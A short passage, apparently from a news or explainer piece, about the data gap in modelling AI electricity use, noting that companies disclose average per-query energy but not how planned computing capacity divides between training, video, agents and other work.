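Modellers would also need data that companies have not published. Google and OpenAI have disclosed how much energy an average query uses, but Spencer and Singh found that no company making such disclosures had said how it would divide its planned computing capacity between training, video, agents and other work. An agent's task can use a thousand times as much energy as a short answer, so without that breakdown modellers would mostly be guessing at even the electricity flow in an AI sector.
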